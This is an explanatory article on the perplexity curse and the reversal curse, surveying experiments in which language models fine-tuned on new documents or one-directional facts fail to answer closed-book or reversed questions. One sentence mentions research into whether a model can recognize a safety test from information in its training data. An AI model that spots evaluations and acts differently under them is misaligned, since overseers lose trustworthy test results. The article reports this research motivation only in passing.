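# Why fine-tuning a language model on a few documents fails to teach it their facts: the perplexity curse and the reversal curse

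## What next-token training measures and what a question asks

The perplexity curse and the reversal curse are two failures of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In both, a model learns to predict a text but still cannot answer simple questions about the facts in it. They matter most to people who want to add knowledge, such as a company's manuals or last month's news, to an existing model by training it a little further on a small set of documents.

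*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wikipedia article on the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* as its example. The sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" appears partway through the article's opening section. A model can train on such an article until it recites every word and still get the question "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" wrong. (The film is only an illustration, since the paper reports scores over a whole set of such questions, not a model's reply to this one.) A person who knew the article by heart would find the question trivial. A model might still fail because of what its training score measures.

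### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Tokens include parts of words because new names and technical terms keep appearing. No fixed list of whole words could cover them all, but smaller pieces can be combined to form words that were not in the training data (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

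Most of the well-known models, GPT, Claude and Llama among them, are autoregressive. They produce text from left to right, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token from the tokens that came before. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how such a model learns. It receives the true text up to some point and outputs its probabilities for the next token. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really comes next. Then the procedure moves on by one token, throws away whatever the model would have guessed, and again supplies the true text. This last detail goes by the name of teacher forcing. Averaged over a text of n tokens, the next-token loss is

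loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make this average smaller. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale:

perplexity = exp(loss)

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a perfect model, which gives probability 1 to every correct token, has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the number of tokens in that vocabulary. A perplexity of 20 therefore means roughly as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

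Researchers normally compute perplexity on text the model has not seen. The tutorial *Language Models* (2023) points out that a powerful enough model can get close to 1, the lowest possible value, on text from its own training set. Such a result would be invalid for comparing general-purpose models, but it looks like complete success to someone trying to teach a model one particular document, because the model's predictions of that document can hardly improve.

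The first and largest round of next-token training, on huge collections of web text, is pre-training. Fine-tuning is any further training of the finished model on new data. If the new data are raw documents and the loss still covers every token, the process is continued pre-training. Instruction-tuning instead uses questions or instructions paired with good responses, and Jiang and colleagues take the loss on the answer alone:

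answer loss = −(1/m) × Σ log P(answer token t | question, answer tokens before t)

where m is the number of tokens in the answer. The two losses differ in what stands to the right of the bar. In continued pre-training it is the document so far, and in instruction-tuning it is a question.

### Testing for the fact

Researchers test whether a model has learned a fact by asking it questions. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares the two ways of asking to exams. In an open-book test, the model can consult outside text while it answers, and in the simplest version the prompt contains the relevant document. In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question and has to answer from its weights.

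The two scores can differ widely even for text the model has already trained on. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of a small open model called nanochat, and each answered far more accurately when the prompt included a passage from its own pre-training data.

Researchers usually mark closed-book answers by exact match. A program strips articles, punctuation and the like from the model's answer and the reference answer, and counts a success only if the resulting strings are identical. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong, and found that only 62% really were. In 20 cases the model had phrased a correct answer differently ("April 15" against "April 15th"), in another 20 the reference list had left out a correct answer, and 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. So a low exact-match score somewhat overstates the failure,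 though this matters less when the questions are unambiguous and the answers are short names or dates, such as the name of a film's editor.

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization, where a model given the start of a training text reproduces the rest exactly, from factual memorization, where it can answer questions about facts that appeared in its training only inside documents. Perplexity on the training text tracks verbatim memorization, but people who train a model on their documents nearly always want factual memorization. Later sections call this knowledge extraction when the test is a question the model has not trained on.

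### How a score near 1 can hide a missing fact

A model can have low perplexity on a document and still predict a new fact in it poorly. Suppose a document has 100 tokens and the model predicts 95 of them with certainty. Those 95 add nothing to the loss, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. The other five carry the document's only new fact, and the model gives each of them a probability of only 0.1. Each adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, to the loss, for a total of about 11.5. The average over 100 tokens is about 0.115, so the perplexity is exp(0.115), or about 1.12.

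Despite that nearly perfect score, the model has not learned the fact. The probability that it produces all five tokens correctly, even when given the true text before each one, is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. A second model that gave each of the 100 tokens a probability of 0.89 would also score 1.12, but it would recite the whole document without a mistake if it always picked its most likely token. In a longer document, the same five badly predicted tokens would raise the perplexity even less. If the document had 1,000 tokens and the model predicted all the others with certainty, the perplexity would be about 1.01.

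This happens because perplexity averages over tokens. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) describes it as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so high probabilities on some tokens can cancel low ones on others. The invented numbers above are extreme, but real documents plausibly follow the same pattern, since grammar and stock phrases are easier to predict than names, dates and figures. The obvious precaution is to check the important tokens individually. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does something similar. It compares pairs of nearly identical prompts and calculates what share of the difference in perplexity comes from the few words that should cause it.

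### What remains at a perplexity of exactly 1

More training removes this first problem. At a perplexity of exactly 1, every token has probability 1, so no name is badly predicted. If averaging were the only problem, the model could now answer the question about the film's editor.

It may still fail, because the question calls on a different probability. Training on the article fits

P("Jennifer Lame" | "Oppenheimer is a 2023 epic biographical thriller film … Editing was handled by")

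while a closed-book question needs

P("Jennifer Lame" | "Question: Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer? Answer:")

Under teacher forcing, training has the model predict the name only after the exact text that precedes it in the article. A lookup table that paired each prefix of the article with the next token would also reach a perplexity of 1, but it would have no entry for the question. Real models often do carry a fact over to new wordings, but they can minimize the loss without doing so. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2020 that this kind of training does not guarantee that a model will learn a given fact.

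As Jiang and colleagues point out, the sentence about editing in the film article does not contain the word "Oppenheimer". The model might need only the few words just before the editor's name to predict it. But to learn the fact in a way that lets it answer a question about the film, it has to work out that "editing" means the editing of this particular film. The training loss falls to zero whether or not the model makes that connection.

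An older experiment suggests that the problem is real and not just a result of averaging. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, trained BART, a model that learns by restoring hidden words, on Wikipedia passages. They then hid only the words that answered their test questions and asked BART to restore them. An answer counted only if BART also reproduced the words right after it, up to the next gap or for ten tokens, so easy words elsewhere in the passage could not make up for a missing answer. BART restored 87.3% of the answers when trained on 20 passages and 66.3% when trained on 547. Yet it failed most closed-book questions, even when trained on few enough passages to retain most of the answers. Forgetting may account for part of this failure, because fine-tuning BART on question-answer pairs before the closed-book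 test damaged some of what it had retained.

BART is a small model from 2020, but newer models show a related gap. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on new biomedical and academic facts. The models answered the questions they had trained on with at least 97% accuracy, but their accuracy was between about 5% and 18% on questions that required them to chain two of these facts together. The training data were question-answer pairs rather than documents, and chaining is harder than plain recall, so this is not the perplexity curse itself. It does show that a model can fit one prompt almost perfectly and still be unable to use the same fact under another.

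### The same mismatch, back to front

The order of the entities can also make the trained probability differ from the queried one. In the article, the film comes first and its editor second, so we call the film the source and the editor the target. A forward query, such as "Who edited *Oppenheimer*?", gives the source and asks for the target. "Which 2023 film did Jennifer Lame edit?" is a reverse query.

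Training on a sentence "A is B" generally raises P(B | A), but answering the reverse question depends on P(A | B). An autoregressive model computes each probability separately from the prompt, and "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings. It does not derive one probability from the other, even though Bayes' rule links them and a human reader would treat the two sentences as one fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) sketches the consequence for learning. An update on "A is B" depends on how well the model predicts B from A, not on any future need to predict A from B, so nothing in the update directly pushes the model to store the link in both directions.

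Berglund and colleagues also define the reversal curse in terms of probability. A model has it if, after training on a name followed by a description, P(name | description) is no higher for the correct name than for a random one. They found this with invented celebrities. The result is much stronger than the model usually answering wrong, because it means the training had no detectable effect in the reverse direction.

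The perplexity curse is a model's failure to answer many questions about a document even after training has reduced its perplexity on that document to the minimum. The reversal curse is a model's failure to retrieve a fact in one order after learning it in the other. Jiang and colleagues modelled the name "perplexity curse" on "reversal curse". The proposed link between the two is that training fits the probability of an answer after one text, while answering the question depends on its probability after another.

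If this hypothesis is right, training on texts that put the words of the query before the answer should help with both curses. However, models can answer some questions in wordings they have never trained on, and the mismatch alone doesn't explain which ones.

### Why small corpora are the hard case

Chatbot users rarely run into either curse, probably because the pre-training data is so large. A well-known fact appears on the web thousands of times, in many wordings and in both orders. Jurafsky and Martin note that web text also contains question-answer pairs, for example in lists of frequently asked questions. For well-known facts, next-token training therefore fits the queried probability directly, and the model doesn't have to generalize from one text to another. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this variety may mask the reversal curse in large models.

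In a small set of documents, each fact appears once or twice, in one wording and one order. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, analyse a heavily simplified model mathematically and find that facts are easier to extract the more often they recur in pre-training. They also find that extraction depends on whether later fine-tuning covers enough of the ways the original text expressed those facts. If it covers too few, the model can store facts that can't be extracted. It is uncertain how far this result for a one-layer network applies to a model with dozens of layers, but it is consistent with the argument from probabilities.

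Repeating the same documents is, on its own, a poor way to teach a model their facts. A model that trains on the same article fifty times fits the same conditional probabilities each time and no new ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents about invented events. When those documents made up half or all of the training data, the models appeared to memorize them word for word, with no observable period of generalization, so the team cut the share to 5%. They also found that models learned least from structured lists of the facts, and more from varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. However, the set of lists was smaller, so the models went through it more often, and the comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

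The small-corpus problem also occurs within huge corpora. Berglund and colleagues note that a few entities get most of the mentions and many others get very few. A minor figure who is mentioned only twice on the whole web, in the same order both times, is in much the same position as the editor in a single film article.

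## Experiments that fine-tune models on new documents

Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known test of the perplexity curse in 2024. They fine-tuned models on new documents, then asked the models closed-book questions about those documents.

### The Wiki2023 experiment

Jiang and colleagues used Meta's open model Llama-2 in two sizes, 7 billion (7B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. They needed text that Llama-2 was unlikely to know, so they built a dataset, Wiki2023, from Wikipedia articles in the category "2023". They kept only the first section of each article, which summarizes the rest and contains many facts. They then had a language model write roughly five questions with short answers for each article.

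The main test uses 256 articles about films. The model trains on these articles but never on the questions about them. Another 1,720 film articles, with their questions, serve as practice material.

The researchers tried two standard methods. The first was continued pre-training alone, in which the 7B model trained on the 256 test articles ten times and the 70B model five times. In the second, the model trained on the test and practice articles, and was then instruction-tuned with one pass through the question-answer pairs for the practice articles. For comparison, they gave the original Llama-2 each question with the relevant article in the prompt.

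| Exact match on questions about the 256 test articles | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, before training | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Closed-book, after continued pre-training | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Closed-book, after continued pre-training and instruction-tuning | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Open-book, before training | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The models did learn something from training, since the 7B model's score roughly tripled and the 70B model gained even more points. But even though perplexity on the articles had reached its minimum, the 7B model still answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as it could with the article in its prompt. After both kinds of training, even the 70B model scored far below a 7B model that had never trained on the articles but had them in its prompt.

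### Accuracy keeps rising as perplexity nears 1

Jiang and colleagues varied the number of epochs (passes through the documents) and the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) when training the 7B model. Closed-book accuracy rose consistently as perplexity approached 1, so perplexity does bear on whether a model learns facts, despite the name "perplexity curse". People training a model in a general skill often stop early, because fitting the training text too closely makes the model worse at other tasks, but stopping early in these experiments would have lowered accuracy.

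Accuracy also differed among runs that had all reached a perplexity of 1. Training for more epochs or with a larger learning rate usually improved accuracy, although the largest rate tested reduced it. One plausible reason is that a perplexity reported as 1.00 can still correspond to a loss of almost 0.005 per token, which further training can lower. Two models that make identical predictions on an article can also make different predictions on a question. Jiang and colleagues hypothesize that more aggressive training makes a model rely less on misleading patterns in the documents.

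As the extra training taught the model more about the new films, the model correctly answered fewer questions from Natural Questions, a 2019 question set that mostly concerns Wikipedia articles of that time.

The perplexity curse therefore limits accuracy. Accuracy improves as training lowers perplexity to 1, and improves further with somewhat more training, but it remains far below the model's open-book score.

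### Forgetting is not the main cause

Instruction-tuning on question-answer pairs, which came after training on the articles, added only 2.7 points to the 7B model's score. Forgetting the articles during this phase probably doesn't explain the small gain, because the score didn't rise when Jiang and colleagues mixed the test articles in with the question-answer pairs. The model scored 30.2% with the articles mixed in and 30.3% without.

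They also instruction-tuned a model on the questions about the practice articles without training it on the articles themselves. It scored 27.1%, no better than a model given only continued pre-training. Practice at answering questions thus seems to help only when the model has also trained on the documents the questions are about.

Another variant bears on the averaging problem, where a few badly predicted names barely affect the average loss because most tokens are easy to predict. The researchers gave full weight in the loss to tokens that appear in the answers, such as the name of a film's editor, and half weight to all the others. Answer recall, the share of questions for which the correct answer appears somewhere in the model's reply, rose only from 31.6% to 32.7%, while another measure of overlap fell slightly. This is what one would expect if the model already predicted the names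 well in the article and the difficulty came from the change of prompt.

Forgetting played a part in the older experiments on BART, but most of the failure remained even after Wang and colleagues greatly reduced the forgetting. They first trained BART on 160 passages, after which it could restore 72.6% of the hidden answers. After they trained it on question-answer pairs, that figure dropped to 10.9%. Human judges accepted its answers to only 6 of 93 test questions, compared with 4 for a BART that had never trained on the passages. When Wang and colleagues put markers around passages and questions to help the model tell the two tasks apart, BART could still restore 51.4% of the hidden answers after the question training, but it answered only 10 of the 93 questions correctly.

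Jiang and colleagues ran the same procedure on GPT-2, an early autoregressive model, which scored about 1% or less. They suspected that studies of such small models had underestimated what fine-tuning can do, and the gains of 18 and 25 points for Llama-2 support that suspicion.

### Weaknesses of the design

Exact match is an especially strict measure here because some reference answers are lists. For example, the reference answer to a question about which aspects of Oppenheimer's life the film focuses on lists his studies, his direction of the Manhattan Project and his 1954 security hearing. Even with the article in the prompt, the 7B model failed exact match on 28% of the questions, though its replies scored 91.5% on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a reply shares with the reference answer.

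The realistic standard for the 7B model is therefore about 72% rather than 100%. But strict marking lowers the open-book score too, so it cannot explain why the model, after continued pre-training, still trails that score by about 45 points on exact match and about 48 on ROUGE-L.

Another concern is that a language model wrote the questions. Jiang and colleagues gave it the article and instructed it to cover every aspect and to name the film in each question. Real users have neither the article nor those instructions, so the researchers also searched Google for similar questions that people had asked, and found 93. The instruction-tuned 7B model answered 21.5% of these correctly, against 30.3% of the machine-written ones. This suggests that the machine-written questions are, if anything, easier than people's questions, though with only 93 of those, some of the difference may be chance.

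Some facts may also have leaked into Llama-2's pre-training data, since studios announce films long before they release them. Leakage, along with lucky guesses, could explain part of the 9.5% and 17.2% that the models scored before training on the new documents. It would raise the closed-book scores and make the curse look milder than it is. Tests on invented biographies, which could not have leaked, gave a similar result. Llama-2 7B's score rose from 2.9% to 29.6% after continued pre-training, compared with 95.2% when the biography was in the prompt.

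None of these flaws weakens the main finding much. The larger limitation is that the main test used only one family of models and short summaries of films.

### Results from other models and documents

A few months earlier, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, had tested three 7B models on events in the United States between August and November 2023. They trained the models on chunks of Wikipedia text, then asked them 910 four-option multiple-choice questions. Mistral's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.4% and Orca2's from 45.6% to 51.1%, while Llama-2's fell from 35.3% to 21.9%. They also tested retrieval, in which a search program finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt. With retrieval instead of fine-tuning, Mistral and Orca2 both scored above 87%.

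This is weaker evidence for the perplexity curse than it looks. Ovadia and colleagues trained for at most five epochs, and the loss was still dropping noticeably with each one, so the models may not have finished learning the text. They also did no instruction-tuning. The scores before training were already well above the 25% expected from chance, because models can often guess a multiple-choice answer from general knowledge.

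The original Wiki2023 dataset is not public, according to *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to rebuild it. That paper's experiments use a version regenerated by the same recipe. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) ran the closest replication in *Where is the answer?*. They trained the chat version of Llama-2 for about 100 epochs on 2,385 film articles from Wiki2023+, a collection they built, and mixed in question-answer pairs for 1,785 of the articles from the start. They filtered out bad questions and estimated that about 95% of the rest were valid. In related runs, perplexity on the training documents was almost 1.00. Yet after ordinary next-token training, the models averaged only 14.9% exact match at 7B, 22.0% at 13B and 31.7% at 70B.

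Those averages are lower than in the original study, partly because Saito and colleagues grouped the questions by the position of the sentence that contains the answer and gave all six groups equal weight, although most questions concern the beginning of an article. The 7B model correctly answered 40.9% of questions about the first sentence, 6.3% about the second and between 8% and 12% about later ones. The 70B model correctly answered 65.3% about the first sentence and between 22% and 28% about the others.

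To test whether later sentences just contain harder facts, Saito and colleagues moved the opening sentence of every article to a later position, trained a new model on the altered articles and asked the same questions. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the sentence itself had not changed. Position alone did not account for all of the low scores, so they think later sentences also tend to be harder.

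They then measured how well each model predicted the moved sentence without the text that had preceded it in training. The later the sentence had appeared in the article, the higher its perplexity. The model could recite the sentence in its original place, but only by relying on the sentences before it. This directly supports the explanation that the curse comes from a mismatch between the training text and the question.

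Their results also qualify the finding that more training helps. Doubling the length of training improved accuracy for the first position but only a little for the others. With the right article in its prompt, Llama-2 7B answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, as judged by ChatGPT. By the same measure, the best fine-tuned model in their main comparison, which used a modified form of next-token training, answered only 50.8% correctly.

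Newer models show the same pattern. In *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) continued pre-training Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on invented five-sentence biographies. Llama 3 8B then gave the right birth date for 82% of the people and the right birth city for 91%, but the right employer, which came last, for only 9%. The 70B version reached 98%, 95% and 66%. When Gao and colleagues changed the order of the facts, accuracy again fell with distance from the person's name. The name appears only in the first sentence, and the later ones use "he", much as the sentence about editing in the *Oppenheimer* article leaves out the film's title.

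### Which facts fine-tuning can add

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) tested what fine-tuning can teach a model. Their first two trials used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one, they trained copies of the model to write in ten different tones, such as sarcastic or formal, and a second model matched 96.3% of the replies to the intended tone. In the other, they trained the model for 40 epochs on 259 full Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. It then correctly answered 11% of the questions about those articles.

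Llama-2, a much weaker model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored higher on films, but the tests differ too much for a fair comparison. The Gemini articles were complete and could run to 30,000 characters, and the questions could be about details as specific as the heat index in one Philippine town on one day.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned nearly 700 models to find out what affects how well fine-tuning teaches facts, and gave each model six kinds of test. They varied the number of facts, the type of fact and the form of the training text, while keeping the amount of text per fact about the same. They used only test questions that a model could answer five times out of five when the information was in its prompt, so wrong answers were unlikely to be due to the questions being too hard.

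The fine-tuned models had more trouble learning numbers than names and categories, especially from articles. They nearly always gave a wrong number of the right order of magnitude. For example, one model answered that a campaign had 912 donors, when the correct number was 578.

Facts that the training text mentioned only in passing were also hard to extract. Some training examples were worked answers to a broader question, with the new fact as one step in the reasoning. Models trained on these did poorly when asked for the fact directly. Even models that could state a fact often failed to use it in reasoning.

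Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though Zhao and colleagues trained on more text and for more epochs as they added facts. Accuracy did not clearly differ between facts about real things and facts about fictional ones.

Articles were among the least effective training formats, and question-answer pairs among the best. The mismatch between training text and question could partly explain this, because models generally did better when the two had a similar form. But models trained on question-answer pairs also beat models trained on articles at filling in the blanks in an article, where the models trained on articles should have had the advantage. Zhao and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. So the form of the training text seems to matter for more than how closely it resembles the test.

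In a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues, models could rarely chain two newly learned facts, but they scored between 77% and 98% on questions where two facts shared an answer. For example, the models learned separately that the same protein carries each of two drugs, and were then asked which protein carries both. The wording was new, but the models had already learned to give that answer for each drug. A chained question is harder because the model first has to retrieve an entity that the question doesn't mention. Larger models still had trouble with chained questions.

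The newest models in these studies belong to families released in 2024, so the exact scores may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Within each study, larger models usually do better but still fall well short.

### Side effects of adding new facts

If models answer so few questions about their training documents, they might simply lack room for new facts. An experiment with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning, suggests otherwise. LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, it uses

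W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Together they contain far fewer numbers than W, and training changes only these.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on up to 3,000 facts that the model could not previously answer questions about. The model learned all of the facts when trained on 500 and 98% when trained on 3,000. But the training data were question-answer pairs, and the test used the same questions. The result shows that a small adapter can store thousands of facts when the question matches the training prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model could extract them from documents.

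Pletenev and colleagues tried to protect a model's older knowledge by adding ten facts it already knew for each new one. The model learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts, which they attribute to slower learning within the ten epochs they allowed, not to a lack of capacity.

Learning even a few new facts made the model considerably worse at questions it could previously answer. Before fine-tuning, it reliably answered 2,732 of the questions in the collection correctly. After it had learned ten new facts, it always got 409 of those wrong. It also never declined to answer, whereas the original model had done so about 15% of the time.

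Its answers also became less varied. The number of different answers across the whole test fell from about 48,000 to 23,000, and in such runs the model answered "Alençon", the name of a French town, more than 9,000 times. Training on 50 or 100 facts did not cause the same collapse. Pletenev and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when the training set is small and consists mostly of new facts, as it would for someone correcting a few errors.

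The model's general ability also declined. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, its score fell from 67.7% to 61.5% after training on ten new facts and was 66.0% after 50. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, its score fell from 38.2% to 30.5% after ten facts and to 29.0% after 500. A smaller set of runs on Mistral 7B showed a similar dip at ten facts and a partial recovery at 100.

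Training on raw documents can also damage a model's ability to answer questions. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama-2 had trouble keeping to the question-and-answer format after several epochs on articles, so they mixed 64 question-answer pairs into the training. Without such a precaution, a low closed-book score might only mean that the model no longer responds properly to questions.

This may have happened to Llama-2 in the experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, where it scored slightly below chance after fine-tuning. With retrieved passages in the prompt, the original Llama-2 scored 58.5% and the fine-tuned version only 32.6%, so the training had also made it worse at using text in its prompt. Mistral and Orca2 each lost about six points in the same comparison.

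## Experiments that fine-tune models on facts stated in one order

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) came across the reversal curse in *Taken out of context*, while studying whether a language model can use information that appears only in its training data, for instance to recognize a safety test described there. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that replies in German, then prompted the model to respond as Pangolin without mentioning German. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, which the researchers attributed to noise in the scoring. After training on 300 paraphrases of each, it succeeded 17% of the time.

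Eight researchers noticed that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not give his name when prompted with "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Seven of them later tested this directly in the 2023 paper that introduced the term "reversal curse".

### The invented celebrities

For their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, each description meant to fit only one person. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the facts into three sets of 30. The name always came first in one set, and the description always came first in another. Facts in the third set appeared in both orders, in separate documents, and were used only for training, so that the model could learn that such facts can be stated in either order. Each fact had 30 paraphrases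 in each order used, which made 3,600 one-sentence documents in all.

After fine-tuning the models, the researchers prompted them with questions and sentence openings that were not in the training text. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

| Exact match, GPT-3 175B | Query in the trained order | Query in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with the name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
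| Facts with the description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is low partly because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The reverse scores are no better than random guessing among names from the training data.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether training had at least made the correct name more likely. For the facts that training had stated name first, they gave the models each description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the 12 models, and in 11 of them the correct name was, on average, slightly less likely than the random one. With only 30 facts, the test could have missed a small benefit.

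### What counts as a valid reversal

Before counting a wrong answer as a reversal failure, one has to check that the original fact determines the answer to the reversed question. Swapping the two halves of every sentence would produce many false statements. If Alice is Bob's mother, then Bob is Alice's child, not her mother. "*Oppenheimer* is a 2023 film" doesn't determine which film a question about "a 2023 film" refers to, since many came out that year.

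Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) spell this out in an appendix to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. They write a fact as A R B, where R is the relation, and its reversal as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. A model passes if, after training on A R B, it predicts A when given B and R⁻¹. "A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand for these two forms. If the fact does not imply a reversed statement, a test that swaps A and B may reward a model for a reversal it should not make.

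The celebrity facts meet this standard because each description picks out one person. Another of the 2023 experiments also meets it, and does not depend on the word "is". Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on instructions for answering 1,100 questions, such as to answer "Charlotte's Web" when someone asks about your favorite book as a child. For some models, every instruction gave the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and for others, every instruction gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For each of 1,000 questions, the training data also included a worked example, with the question followed by its answer. The test used the remaining 100.

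Models trained with the question before the answer got more than 80% of these right, while those trained with the answer first got less than 7%. The answer-first models' accuracy fluctuated between 0% and 7% over 20 epochs, and even their few correct answers were probably luck. Each answer fits the subject of its question, so a model that picks a plausible answer from its training data will sometimes be right.

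This is in one respect stronger evidence than the celebrity results. The models that read answers first had seen a thousand question-answer pairs in both orders, because of the worked examples, but this did not help them answer the other hundred questions.

### What failed to help

Berglund and colleagues tried hard to make their models generalize, since a negative result means little if a better training setup would have overturned it. Besides the paraphrases and the facts shown in both orders, they made these changes to the celebrity experiment:

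- They increased the size of GPT-3 from 350 million parameters to 175 billion. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero.
- They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-1 7B, with the same result.
- They enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases per fact, about 40,000 documents. The smallest GPT-3 then scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse.
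- They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short string of artificial input tokens. Llama-1 7B learned one celebrity's description this way, but the right description made her name no more predictable than a wrong one did.

Berglund and colleagues tested some of these settings only lightly. They ran the larger dataset once, on the smallest model, and tried prompt tuning on a single fact. They acknowledge that a setting they did not try might avoid the curse, and later work found one that partly avoids it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the forward facts. A model with one billion parameters then went from near zero to about 50% on reverse queries.

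Without such additions, newer models fail in the same way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on the celebrity data, with half of the facts shown in both orders. The model's accuracy on the reverse of the other half was still near 0%. They also trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts, all but 200 of them in both orders, and it scored near 0% on the reverse of those 200. Seeing many facts in both orders apparently does not teach a model to reverse the others.

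Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, including the reasoning-oriented Qwen3.5. On the T-REx collection of facts, the three models scored between 87% and 100% in the trained order and between 0% and 2.8% in reverse. The highest reverse score in the study came from Llama 3.1 8B, which named the right parent 15.9% of the time after training on facts stated from parent to child.

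### What invented facts leave open

The celebrity facts are few and artificial. They are paired at random to stop a model from guessing, but this also removes clues that real facts offer. A real name often suggests a country or a period, and a real chemist's name is likely to appear near other mentions of chemistry. Each training document was also just one short sentence, whereas a real article about a director will usually mention the film several times, sometimes before the director's name and sometimes after it.

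The experiments show that a model trained on facts in one order does not automatically learn them in the other. They can't show how often someone who fine-tunes a model on ordinary documents would run into this problem. Berglund and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may treat synthetic facts differently from those in its pre-training data.

A model could have learned the reverse fact and still not produce it when asked, because language models learn to predict what people write, which is not always what is true. One way to check is to have the model choose the name from a list instead of generating it.

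### When the answer is among the options

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, did this with the same celebrities. They fine-tuned six Llama, Vicuna and Mistral chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the facts stated in one order and left out those stated in both. They then asked the models open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. They scored each open question by the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%.

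| Range of scores across the six models | Trained with the name first | Trained with the description first |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, name given | 91.5–97.4% | 4.9–11.1% |
| Open question, description given | 0.3–3.9% | 84.6–94.2% |
| Multiple choice, name given | 65.3–74.7% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Multiple choice, description given | 64.8–78.3% | 22.3–31.4% |

The reversal curse appears on open questions but not on multiple-choice ones. Models that had learned "Daphne Barrington is the director…" could almost never name her when asked who the director was, but they usually picked her name from a list of four.

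For facts learned with the description first, by contrast, the models could name the person when asked an open question. But they did no better than chance when the same name was one of four options, even though the question gave the description first, as the training text had.

Lin and colleagues explain both results with what they call a thinking bias, meaning that models start from the name when they recall a fact about a person. A model trained with the name first can therefore recall the description of each person in the list of options and choose the one that fits. A model trained with the description first can't do this, because it never learned to get from the name to the description.

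To test this, they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The facts the models wrote began with a name in at least 70% of cases, and usually in more than 90%, even when the question supplied only a description. In one example, the question described the composer of an underwater symphony. The correct option was Uriah Hawthorne, but the model wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and then chose Pendleton. The chat models also tended to start with the name before any fine-tuning, when the facts were about 149 real celebrities.

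One weakness of this evidence is that English sentences about people tend to start with the name anyway, so the form of the written fact may not show how the model found it. Writing the fact down before answering also changed the scores. When the models were given the description, the scores of three of the four rose from 27–29% to 42–48% on facts learned with the description first. This suggests that the models still had the knowledge but the multiple-choice format kept them from using it.

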